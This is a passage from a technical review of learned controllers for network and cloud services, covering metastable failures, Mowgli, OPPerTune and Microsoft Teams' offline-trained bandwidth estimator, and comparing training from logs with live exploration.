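*Analyzing Metastable Failures* (2025) describes a *metastable* failure as one in which a service stays degraded after the original cause has gone. Google's example of a service that crashes at 11,000 requests a second and does not recover at 9,000 fits this description. Live exploration is particularly dangerous where such failures are possible, because a single bad trial could start one that doesn't end by itself.

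Li and colleagues deployed their policy in a Java computing service. They report that it reacted faster than the alternatives, and that none of them beat it on both throughput and tail latency. Metastable failures are hard to learn about from logs, though, because they are rare. A well-run service may have few examples in its logs, and a policy can't learn much about rejecting requests in situations that the old controller never recorded.

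Video calls provide a direct comparison between learning from logs and learning live. A rate controller decides how much data a call sends each second. Sending too much makes packets queue up and the video freeze, while sending too little makes the picture needlessly poor. In *Mowgli*, Agarwal, Pan and colleagues (2024) trained such a controller by trial and error on a testbed and compared the calls during training with calls under Google's standard rule. During training, the average data rate was worse in 62% of calls, and the video froze more often in 43%.

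This happened even though a fallback returned control to the standard rule whenever the learner overused the network. Agarwal and colleagues explain that the fallback acts only after severe trouble has begun. It also can't catch a controller that degrades the picture by sending far too little data, because such a controller never overuses the network.

Their own system learns only from the standard rule's logs. It can still produce a better controller than the rule, because the rule often makes the right change too late. In one example the rule took three seconds to slow down after the network's capacity dropped, and in another it took 40 seconds to speed up again. The learner can use the good data rates in the logs but switch to them earlier. It also lowers its estimates for any action that the logs never show in a similar situation.

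Compared with the standard rule, Mowgli raised average data rates by 15–39% and reduced freezes by 60–100%. Its average data rates were within about 13% of those achieved by controllers that learned live, and its freeze rates were within 19%. In these tests, an operator could have avoided exploration on users' calls while giving up fairly little performance.

### Reports from production

Operators of large video-call services told Agarwal and colleagues that disruption during training was their biggest concern about learned controllers. Few operators publish figures on this disruption. Of the tests on running software covered here, only AWARE reports how violations were spread over training, and it used replayed traffic. Reports from 2025 and 2026 have not supplied the missing figures.

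One reason is that few such controllers exist. Khilji and colleagues report that in 2026 fixed rules still handle load balancing and service placement in production, and that the evidence for learned resource allocation comes only from simulation. For autoscaling, their example is Google's Autopilot, which adds machine learning to a conventional rule. According to Qiu and colleagues, Autopilot picks the variant of the rule that would have performed best on a job's past data. It can therefore compare variants without running a bad one on the live job.

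*OPPerTune* (2024), a Microsoft system, adjusts the settings of real applications after deployment. Its developers warn that experimenting at that stage may slow a service down or disrupt it. They deployed it on two business applications in Azure, and in experiments it reduced the 95th percentile latency of microservice applications by more than half compared with settings that experts had chosen in advance. That figure doesn't show how many minutes of poor performance occurred during tuning.

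The strongest recent evidence from real users comes from Microsoft Teams. In *Human-in-the-Loop Bandwidth Estimation*, Khairy, Mittag and colleagues (2025) trained a controller that estimates how much bandwidth a call can use. They considered live exploration unsafe and trained the controller on records of about a million calls made under the existing rule. The reward is a weighted average of audio and video quality, as predicted by models the team trained on human ratings, and it includes no explicit penalty for delay or lost packets.

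In a live comparison with the old rule, the share of calls that users rated as poor fell by 11.41% in relative terms (for example, from 10% to about 8.9%). The controller now runs in Teams for millions of people a day. The live comparison is much better evidence of a benefit to users than any simulated score, but it did not test penalties during exploration, because the learner never explored on live calls.

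It also does not address fairness. The reward measures only the quality of the call, although the call may share its slowest link with other people's traffic. A controller could raise its score by taking bandwidth from a neighbour's download, and neither the reward nor the users' ratings would show this.
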